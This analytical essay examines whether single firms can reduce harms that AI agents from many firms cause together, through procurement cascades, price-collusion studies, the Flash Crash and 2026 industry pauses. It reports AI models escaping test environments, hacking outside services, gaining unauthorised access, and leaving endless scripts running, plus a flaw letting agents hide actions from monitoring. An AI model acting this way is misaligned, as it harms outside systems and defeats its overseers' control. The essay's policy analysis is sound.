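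Deployers can reduce this risk by allowing their agents to connect only to approved services. A regulator could require hospitals to do this, since it knows where they are and can inspect them. Suppliers could also refuse automated orders from outside approved marketplaces. These measures depend on finding an organisation responsible for the agent. If an agent copied itself, paid for its own computing power and kept running after its owner tried to shut it down, ordering the owner to stop it would achieve nothing. The companies hosting the copies might be the only ones able to stop them, and they would first have to identify which copies they were responsible for.

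## How much one firm's withdrawal reduces the harm

When firm A withdraws its agents, whether by choice or on a regulator's orders, the step is worthwhile only if the harm then falls. The effect problem is that it may not fall enough. A single firm can reduce some of the harms that many firms' agents cause together, but not others. Whether it can depends on how the harm grows with the firms' activity, and on how much of A's activity its rivals take over.

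### Four forms of harm

The calculations below are illustrative. They use the same five equal firms, each with 20% of the agent activity, and A withdraws completely.

In the simplest case, every agent adds the same amount of harm whatever the others do. Suppose each automated enquiry takes a supplier's staff two minutes, and A's agents send 20% of the enquiries. If A leaves and nobody replaces its agents, the staff spend 20% less time on enquiries. If rivals take over 80% of A's activity, the harm falls by only 4%. In general, the withdrawal of a firm with a share *a* of the activity reduces an additive harm by *a*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the degree of substitution (80% in the second case).

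Other harms arise only when agents from different firms meet. For example, if A's agents write dates with the day first and B's with the month first, orders between them may arrive in the wrong month. If agents meet at random, this harm is proportional to the chance that two agents come from different firms. Five firms, each with a 0.2 share of the activity, form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. Each pair has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.80. Without A, 4 × 3 = 12 pairs remain and the total is 0.48. The harm falls by 40%, twice A's share of the activity, because every meeting has two parties and A was one of them in eight of the 20 pairs.

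If rivals take over all of A's activity, each of the four remaining firms has a quarter of the market, and the total is 12 × 0.25² = 0.75, about 6% less than before. The total falls only because more agents now meet others from their own firm. If those meetings went wrong as often as meetings between different firms, the harm would not change.

A threshold harm occurs only above a certain level of activity. Suppose five firms each account for a fifth of activity, and a supplier's ordering system crashes whenever activity exceeds 70% of its present level. If A leaves, activity falls to 80% and the system still crashes. If B leaves too, it falls to 60% and the crashes stop. Neither withdrawal would have stopped them alone. Two withdrawals are enough only if rivals take over no more than a quarter of the lost activity. If rivals take over 80% of it, activity would still be at 84% after four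 of the five firms had left.

Some harms occur only if every firm takes part. If five sellers keep their prices high without any agreement, one seller that keeps its price low can end the harm by winning their customers and forcing them to lower theirs.

| Form of harm | Before | A leaves, no substitution | A leaves, 80% substitution | A leaves, full substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.00 | 0.80 (−20%) | 0.96 (−4%) | 1.00 (no change) |
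| Meetings between different firms | 0.80 | 0.48 (−40%) | 0.69 (−14%) | 0.75 (−6%) |
| Threshold at 70% of activity | Occurs | Occurs | Occurs | Occurs |
| Needs all five firms | Occurs | Ends | Ends | Ends |

The procurement cascade doesn't fit any single row. If *r* is proportional to the number of agents that reorder at once, *r* is additive, but the number of failed orders rises ever more steeply with it. When A withdraws its fifth of the agents, *r* falls from 0.85 to 0.68, and the total for each initial failure drops by more than half, from 6.7 failed orders to 3.1. If 80% of A's agents are replaced, *r* falls only to about 0.82 and failures fall by only 18%. Once *r* is above 1, the cascade behaves like a threshold harm. A's withdrawal alone could bring *r* back below 1 only if *r* was under 1.25 and nobody replaced A's agents.

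### Petrol stations in Germany

The clearest evidence for a harm that occurs only when every firm takes part comes from German petrol stations. Since August 2013, they have had to report each price change to a public authority in real time, which gives researchers a nearly complete record of the market. Assad, Clark and colleagues used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. Their data ran from January 2016 to December 2018, according to their 2021 working paper of the same title.

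Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers had to infer it from prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a short summary of the research, describe four signs that they looked for:

- how many times a day a station changed its price;
- how fast it responded to competitors;
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil;
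- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each sign, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

A station with a better manager might both buy the software and earn more, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but its decision should not depend on any one station's manager. Using this method, they found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average.

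The average includes stations with no local competitor, which gained nothing from adopting. In markets with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if all of them had adopted. Clark and Ershov report that margins in those markets rose by almost 40% relative to markets where no station had adopted. In the working paper's closer analysis of markets with two stations, average prices and margins did not change when only one adopted, but margins began to rise about a year after both had. By then, each station had become more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, so undercutting was no longer profitable.

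So in a town with two stations, either one could have prevented the increase by continuing to set prices as before, but neither had a financial incentive to. Assad and colleagues put the rise in margins at 3.2 cents per litre where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. A station that sold, for illustration, two million litres a year would have given up €64,000 a year by not adopting it, and motorists would have received the benefit.

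*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) uses the German fuel market as an example of harm that no single system caused. That is a fair description of the blame, but in the two-station markets, each party could have stopped the harm on its own.

The finding applies to stations, which are deployers, and does not carry over directly to the companies that develop the software. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If such a supplier withdrew its product, some stations might go back to setting prices by hand, while others would buy a competitor's. If every station in a town ended up with an algorithm again, the high margins could return. A software supplier's customers can replace it, unlike A in the table above, which is one of the five participants needed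 for the harm and has no substitute. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody directly observes which algorithm each station uses, so the study cannot show whether one supplier's withdrawal would have affected both stations in a town or only one.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that one abstainer is always enough. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models firms whose pricing technology can differ in quality, and finds that all of them can obtain higher prices when only one adopts the better kind. The better technology gives a firm an advantage by letting it change prices more often and commit briefly to a rule for changing them. A slower rival in such a market would technically be an abstainer but would still charge more.

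### Pricing by language models

Experiments with language models let researchers change one seller at a time. The basic design comes from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. They see each other's past prices and their own sales, and are told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. Prices quickly rise above the competitive level, which is the price each seller would choose if it considered only the current round. In the August 2026 version, the researchers report the same result when the two sellers use different pricing agents, and with the more recent model GPT-5.2.

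*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a difference between the sellers lowers prices. Most of the agents in the study ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with full price data, one with less | 7% |
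| One agent, one older learning algorithm | 2% or 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

If one of two sellers changed its behaviour, the harm would fall from 22% to 11% if it were additive, and to zero if it required both sellers. Most of the results lie between these values, so one seller's change usually reduced the harm by at least half without ending it. The exception is the pair of models of different sizes, where the larger model led and the smaller one followed at almost the same high price. A seller that only switched to a smaller model would have barely reduced the harm.

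The last three rows suggest that a firm could make collusion worse by leaving the market altogether. Prices were 3% above the competitive level with five sellers and 11% above it with four, presumably because a smaller group finds it easier to keep prices up. The competitive price itself is also higher when there are fewer sellers. If the same pattern held when a seller left a running market, a seller concerned about collusion would do more good by staying and setting its prices in some other way. However, Keppo and colleagues compared separate markets that had a fixed number of sellers from the start, and did not observe a seller leaving.

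The effect of a developer's withdrawal also depends on which model its customers choose next. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using inexpensive Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. In some markets all four sellers used the same model, in some two sellers used one model and two used another, and in the rest each seller used a different model. Lee ran each combination twenty times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and a monopolist would have charged 2.05.

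The next table uses Lee's average prices to estimate what would happen if one provider withdrew its model and both of its sellers moved to another. The estimates compare separate markets, since no seller in the experiment changed models.

| Market before | Model withdrawn | Replacement | Average price before | Average price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | Gemini | Claude | 1.82 | 1.56 |
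| Two Gemini, two Claude | Gemini | Claude | 2.08 | 1.91 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | Claude | DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Gemini | 1.56 | 2.08 |

Substitution is complete in every row, but the price falls by 14% in the first and rises by a third in the last. Results varied a good deal between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the increase in the last row is large compared with that variation. Arithmetic with market shares misses these price changes because it assumes that a replacement agent is identical to the one it replaces.

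Lee attributes this to how the models start. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about thirty rounds, then rarely responded when a rival undercut them. Gemini's prices stopped falling at the highest level, so markets that included Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. But when Gemini shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek, Gemini's sellers earned less than their rivals, who priced a few cents below them. Withdrawing Gemini would lower prices most, but it may therefore cost Gemini's sellers less than it costs the rivals who price just below them.

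The markets with four different models came close to the competitive price, at 1.41 on average. If one provider withdrew from such a market, the seller using its model would have to adopt one of the other three. Two sellers would then share a model, and the other two would each use a different one. Lee did not test that combination.

How a seller uses its model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets where the cheapest seller gets all the customers and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents kept prices high if they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and occasionally updated a range of likely prices, drove prices down when they competed with each other. So a deployer could reduce the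 harm without withdrawing its agent.

But a change by one seller may not be enough to bring prices down. When Bichler and colleagues matched an agent that saw full histories with one that saw only summaries, the better-informed agent could set a high price, and its rival learned to price just below it. The better-informed agent then occasionally cut its price for a short time to win some sales. Both sellers' prices could remain above cost. Unlike the abstainer in a German town, which kept margins down, a seller like the less-informed agent raises its price along with its rival's.

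### The Flash Crash

Cascades are over in minutes, while price collusion builds up over many rounds. The firms in a cascade rarely play equal parts. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported their official investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

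Much of the trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the futures regulator's commissioners, recounts that buyers were already scarce that afternoon when one institutional firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. The program set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m.

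High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many contracts and began to resell them to one another. According to the report's figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the most intense fourteen seconds these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume without bringing in buyers who meant to keep what they bought. A program that treats high volume as a sign of a healthy market will keep selling. In the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27, the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5%.

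The effect of one firm's withdrawal would have depended on the firm. If the institutional seller had held back, or had set its program to stop selling below a certain price, up to 35,000 contracts would have stayed out of a market that could not absorb them. If a single high-frequency trader had left, the rest could have kept passing contracts among themselves. The fall might even have deepened, because a market already short of buyers would have lost another. Similarly, in the procurement market, if A's agents worked for suppliers and A withdrew them, the rerouted orders would go to fewer suppliers and *r* would probably rise.

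Nobody can test whether the crash would have happened without the large sale. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" and noted that bad news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. In such a market, another large order might have set off a similar fall. Still, the crash is poor evidence for the claim that no single firm can reduce such a harm. It suggests that a few firms can reduce it a great deal, and that it may be hard to tell beforehand which ones.

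### Agents that keep each other busy

Two agents are enough to cause some harms. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own email accounts, chat access and permission to run commands on a server. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One test was whether two agents could trap each other in an endless exchange.

A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The two agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That is very little computing for nine days, but nothing in the instructions would have stopped them. During the exchange, they took on a project of their own and designed a protocol for coordinating agents.

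This harm has the same form as the one in the German towns, since the exchange ends as soon as either agent stops replying. The incentives are much better, though. An owner who pays for an agent's useless messages saves money by switching it off, and in an earlier incident that looked like a loop, the agents' owner did just that to Flux. (The agents had not in fact been looping, because a user had kept prompting them.)

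Processes may still be running after a firm withdraws its agent. Flux had scheduled a recurring job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash, and switching off Ash would not have cancelled it. In another test, a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file that each check would modify. Ash started two scripts that ran indefinitely and reported that the setup was complete. A firm that withdraws an agent therefore has to find and stop whatever the agent has started.

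The test provides less evidence about different firms because Ash and Flux both ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which could have stopped both agents. In another attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and talked to this supposed copy for about six minutes, a conversation that Ash's departure would not have ended.

### How much rivals take over

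In most of these cases, whether a developer's withdrawal is worthwhile depends on how much of its activity rivals take over. In the procurement market, A can lower *r* from 0.85 to the limit of 0.8 only if rivals take over less than about 71% of its activity. Data on providers' market shares and on how customers have behaved when a provider restricted access would help predict the share that rivals would take over.

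The best public data on market shares come from OpenRouter, a service that routes software's requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI*, a blog summary of that research, puts Anthropic's share of coding requests and requests that call outside tools at around 60%. Agents work by calling tools, so this share reflects agent activity more closely than a share of total traffic would. But the figure is second-hand, and OpenRouter's data omit the many large customers who buy directly from developers.

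If one firm had 60% of the agents in a market and four others had 10% each, the effect of one firm's withdrawal would depend heavily on which firm withdrew.

| Form of harm | The 60% firm leaves | A 10% firm leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, no substitution | −60% | −10% |
| Additive, 80% substitution | −12% | −2% |
| Meetings between different firms, no substitution | −80% | −30% |
| Threshold at 70%, no substitution | Ends | Occurs |
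| Threshold at 70%, 80% substitution | Occurs | Occurs |

The large firm could end the threshold harm alone if rivals took over no more than half of its activity. Rivals might struggle to serve so many new customers at once, which would keep substitution low for a while. The claim that one company's response makes no difference is therefore hard to defend for the large firm, though it is much more plausible for each of the small ones.

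Shares can also change fast. In *One year of OpenRouter*, CodeSOTA (2026) calculates that Chinese developers' share of the tokens of the service's nine largest providers rose from 15% to 52% in the year to April 2026. Most of this change could have come from new uses, without any existing customer leaving, so it doesn't prove that customers readily switch providers. The total grew elevenfold that year, which means the other providers' traffic must have grown about sixfold even as their share fell from 85% to 48%. Token counts also give little weight to expensive models, whose tokens can cost 10 to 30 times as much.

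Market shares don't measure what customers do when they lose access. OpenRouter's users can switch unusually easily because they can reach a rival's model through the same connection, whereas a hospital would probably need weeks to change its purchasing agent. Following the same customers for some weeks before and after a provider restricted a model would give a better estimate. The records would need to separate customers who moved to a competitor, the only ones who count towards substitution, from those who took another model from the same provider or went back to doing the work by hand.

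## Whether firms act or wait for others

Even if firm A could reduce the harm by withdrawing its agents, it might prefer to wait for a rival to withdraw its own. In the two games, each firm makes its best choice, but real people and companies may behave better or worse. Researchers have had volunteers play similar games for real money. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had to decide, more than once, whether to stop some of their work while their competitors carried on.

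### Groups with a shared target

Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in 2008 that closely resembles the threshold game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reproduced part of it, describes the rules. Six players each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The group's goal was to collect €120. If it reached the goal, its members kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the version.

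A player who contributes €2 in every round ends with €20. The table compares this with what each player would keep, on average, if nobody contributed.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player keeps if all contribute €20 | Each player keeps on average if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

The players earn more by reaching the goal together only in the 90% version. Even in that version, only about half of the groups reached it, and most groups across the three versions failed.

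According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, players contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups missed the target by a small margin. A near miss leaves players worse off than if nobody had contributed. If a group in the 90% version stops at €118, each player has about €20 left and a one-in-ten chance of keeping it, which is worth about €2, compared with €4 if nobody had contributed. Two firms that pause in the threshold game and are never joined by a third are also worse off than if neither had paused.

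The players therefore did not simply wait for one another, but half of the groups still failed, even though cooperation would have left each player with five times as much money on average.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew that they needed €120. In experiments published in 2012 and 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg studied what happens when players don't know the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) summarises the research on this question. Groups that know the threshold can coordinate well enough to stay on the safe side of it. When groups don't know it, coordination collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed", although players still cooperate more than they do without any threshold.

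The summary is more optimistic about known thresholds than Milinski's results are. One reason may be that a group that crosses the threshold in the summarized experiments always suffers the loss, whereas Milinski's players always had some chance of escaping it.

The threshold game helps to explain the collapse. In the original version, the firms know that three of them must pause, so the third firm to pause gains 10 and loses 3. Suppose instead that nobody knows how many pauses are necessary, and that every number from one to five is equally likely. Each further pause then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. This is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to every firm, but the firm that pauses still loses 3. These are the payoffs of the linear game, in which every firm waits. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

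A little uncertainty about how many firms must pause does less damage. If the firms can rule out one and five, the second, third and fourth pauses each raise the chance of success by a third, which is worth about 3.3. That is just above the cost of pausing, so no firm in a group of four would gain by dropping out. With four possible numbers, each pause is worth at most 2.5, which is less than the cost, so firms would drop out. Better measurement could therefore help a lot even if it never identified the exact danger point.

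For most harms that agents cause together, nobody knows the danger point. The five firms in the procurement market have agreed on a limit of 0.8, but hospitals might manage at 0.85 or run out of gloves at 0.75. Knowing this, each firm can tell itself that its own agents are unlikely to push the market past the danger point.

An agreed limit works better if reaching it has a set consequence. Suppose the operator stops all automated reordering for an hour whenever *r* reaches 0.8. The firms still do not know at what point hospitals would run out of gloves, but they know they will face a loss at 0.8, so they have a reason to slow their agents before then.

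### From volunteers to large companies

The experiments are hard to apply to AI companies because the participants were student volunteers playing for €40. Some of the differences could make companies more likely to act than the students were, and others less likely.

Several differences between the volunteers and real companies should make companies more cooperative. The volunteers played ten rounds, whereas five firms in one market may face the same decision for years. If all five have been pausing in the linear game, a firm that waits gets 8 instead of 7. But if the other firms see this and never pause again, it gives up 7 at every later trigger. Waiting then benefits the firm only if the chance of another trigger is below one in eight. This calculation assumes that the others can see who waited and will stop pausing in response, though that would also hurt them.

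Companies can also talk to one another. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, even if the players came from different cultures. Communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behaviour of committed free-riders. AI companies may find this harder, because antitrust lawyers will want to approve what they say to one another.

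Other differences between Milinski's experiment and the procurement market make firms more likely to wait. Milinski's players learned after every round what each member of the group had contributed, but A may not know whether B has slowed its agents. The players also stood to lose their own money, while much of the harm in the procurement market falls on hospitals. A manager who pauses the firm's agents must explain the lost revenue to shareholders, who may not care about the failed orders.

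Finally, Milinski's players all started with the same amount of money, whereas AI companies have unequal resources. The study that reproduced the experiment also gave players in some groups unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. According to its title, these groups divided the effort unjustly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which conditions help cooperation than of how often five large firms would cooperate.

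### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

The clearest example of an AI company changing its commitments because of its rivals came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had applied regardless of what its rivals did. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained that the change was "driven by a collective action problem".

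Anthropic argued that overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive put it more bluntly, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

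Anthropic's argument is largely about the effect problem, although the company calls this a collective action problem. If incentives were the only difficulty, a company that paused alone would still make the world safer, at its own expense. Anthropic claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That may be true of a race to build the most powerful model, though not of slower agents in the procurement market.

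Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. But the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic adopted the safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

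The company also found the political climate hostile to regulation, and did not expect to be able to meet some later requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a US research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND judged that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community.

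The new policy replaced the old pledge with narrower promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety and delay its work as long as that takes. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay its work.

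These promises leave out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The second promise applies only if every relevant rival takes part. If Anthropic had four such rivals and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

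Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the abandoned commitments include one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and treats the change as a question of trust. He notes that Karnofsky, who had explained if-then commitments to a general audience in 2024, advocated the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. In Anthropic's defence, GovAI points out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

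The critics' point about trust matters for any plan that relies on voluntary pledges. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before the situation it feared had arisen, so other firms have less reason to rely on a promise that its maker can rewrite.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer

Six months later, both companies stopped some of their work without any agreement.

OpenAI acted first, after its models broke out of a test environment in July. According to Fortune (2026), the models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest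 planned run on hold and continued with smaller ones. OpenAI later reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI had already slowed work on its Astra model for a different reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was concerned about what the model could do in cyberattacks. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

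Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had reported three incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An error in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, this time after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

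Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OODA Loop reported that most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but that some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. According to Gizmodo, the company did not say when the outside tests would restart. It told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which it tests its models.

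There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic paused because the other had, or waited for the other before resuming. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause, but each company had its own incidents to deal with, and Anthropic revealed its pauses only after much of the paused training had restarted. The rest of the industry did not clearly join them either. PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

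Anthropic began some of its defensive work before the July disclosures, so they cannot have been the only reason for its caution. From early April, it moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. Gizmodo notes that the company decided around then not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's cybersecurity risks.

### The autumn pauses and the shelved release

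In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. After fixing these, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause had lasted 11 days.

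The fixes may not have removed the danger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and the research organisation Redwood Research had found several further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

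In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly made such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. It did not quantify the cost, and it has an interest in stressing it because it wants shared standards. Still, the pause shows that OpenAI does not always wait for assurance about its rivals before acting.

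During the same pause, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. No competitor is known to have held back a model in response, though Anthropic suspended public releases of its new frontier models about two months later.

Anthropic's largest step was to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports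 that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. UNN reports that the extra time has already helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thinks the delay became acceptable because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems and Chinese developers were falling further behind. If so, Anthropic did take its rivals into account, but it did not need a promise from them because it could see that they had slowed down.

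Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks and whose shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. But the rise does not support the idea that investors always punish a firm for slowing down.

By 30 November, no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also called for legislation to pace the frontier of AI, which would require everyone to take such steps.

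### When the blame is shared

These cases count against the strongest form of the incentive problem, in which no firm ever acts first. But in most of them, the firm was responding to something its own models had done. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. These were clearly the actions of OpenAI's agents and not, for example, Anthropic's, so OpenAI alone would have had to answer for the next incident.

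The linear game shows how much the division of blame can matter. One firm's pause is worth 10 in total, or 2 to each of the five firms. Suppose that this benefit consists of avoiding lawsuits and lost customers. Pausing costs A 3, and its agents behave the same way, however the blame is divided. If everyone would blame A alone, pausing saves A the full 10, so A pauses. If the blame would fall equally on all five firms, pausing saves A only 2, so A waits. A would still pause if three firms shared the blame equally, since it would save 3.3, but not if four did.

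OpenAI slowed Astra in August and Anthropic delayed a model in November. Neither decision followed an incident of this kind, so they are somewhat better evidence that a firm may act before it is to blame for anything. But each firm was acting on its own unreleased model. If OpenAI had released Astra and someone had used it for a devastating cyberattack, the public would have known which company built it.

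None of the pauses shows what happens when agents from several firms cause harm together and each firm can blame the others. After a morning of failed orders in the procurement market, neither A's managers nor B's would have an incident report naming their own firm.

The pauses also applied to training, testing and unreleased models, so customers could keep using the products they already had. Firm A, however, would have to slow down agents that hospitals were already paying for.

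## Whether the trigger can be observed and the harm traced

Someone has to notice the cascade before anyone can respond to it. Firm A can see every order its own agents place, but its log for that morning looks normal. It shows that a supplier failed, A's agents cancelled and reordered within seconds, and some of the new orders failed too.

If A calculated *r* from this log, its figure would be far too low. Each failed order causes 0.85 further failures on average, and if the five firms' agents mix at random, only a fifth of those failures are A's own, so A would count 0.17. Even if four of the five firms pooled their logs, they would count only 0.68, which is below the limit of 0.8. A could correct this by multiplying its count by five, but only if it knew its share of the market and could assume that its rivals' agents behave like its own.

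A company may see everything its own agents do and still miss a harmful pattern that those agents form with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap.

### What monitoring the whole market would need

Reid and colleagues recommend that participants in a market with common rules share incident reports, and that the infrastructure combine their data into measures of the whole population. To measure *r*, the operator would need to know when each order was placed, which failed order it replaces, if any, and how much stock each supplier had at that moment. It would also need the number of orders that fail on a quiet day. Without these records, it could mistake a cascade for an ordinary shortage of gloves.

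In an open environment, no platform sits between the agents, so nobody can see all their interactions. Organisations could pool their records voluntarily or estimate the whole from the part they can see, but Reid and colleagues consider these methods early-stage. Careful organisations are also more likely to volunteer their records, and if their agents reorder more slowly than most, the estimate of *r* will be too low.

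Some researchers want to detect harms that nobody has defined in advance. Reid and colleagues cite a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to map which agents influence which others and look for places where capability is building up. The infrastructure to do this in open environments does not exist yet.

### Agents without known owners

A reading of 0.85 shows that the market is in trouble, but not whose agents are responsible. To find out, investigators have to join records from several companies, which they can do only if the records identify agents in the same way. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a log that reveals any tampering. Each company would also cryptographically sign its own records, which would prevent it from later disowning them but would not prove that the recorded actions took place.

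Even a complete log is of little use without reliable identities, because an agent that has caused trouble can return under another name. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 known owners, which Reid and colleagues treat as some evidence of fabricated identities.

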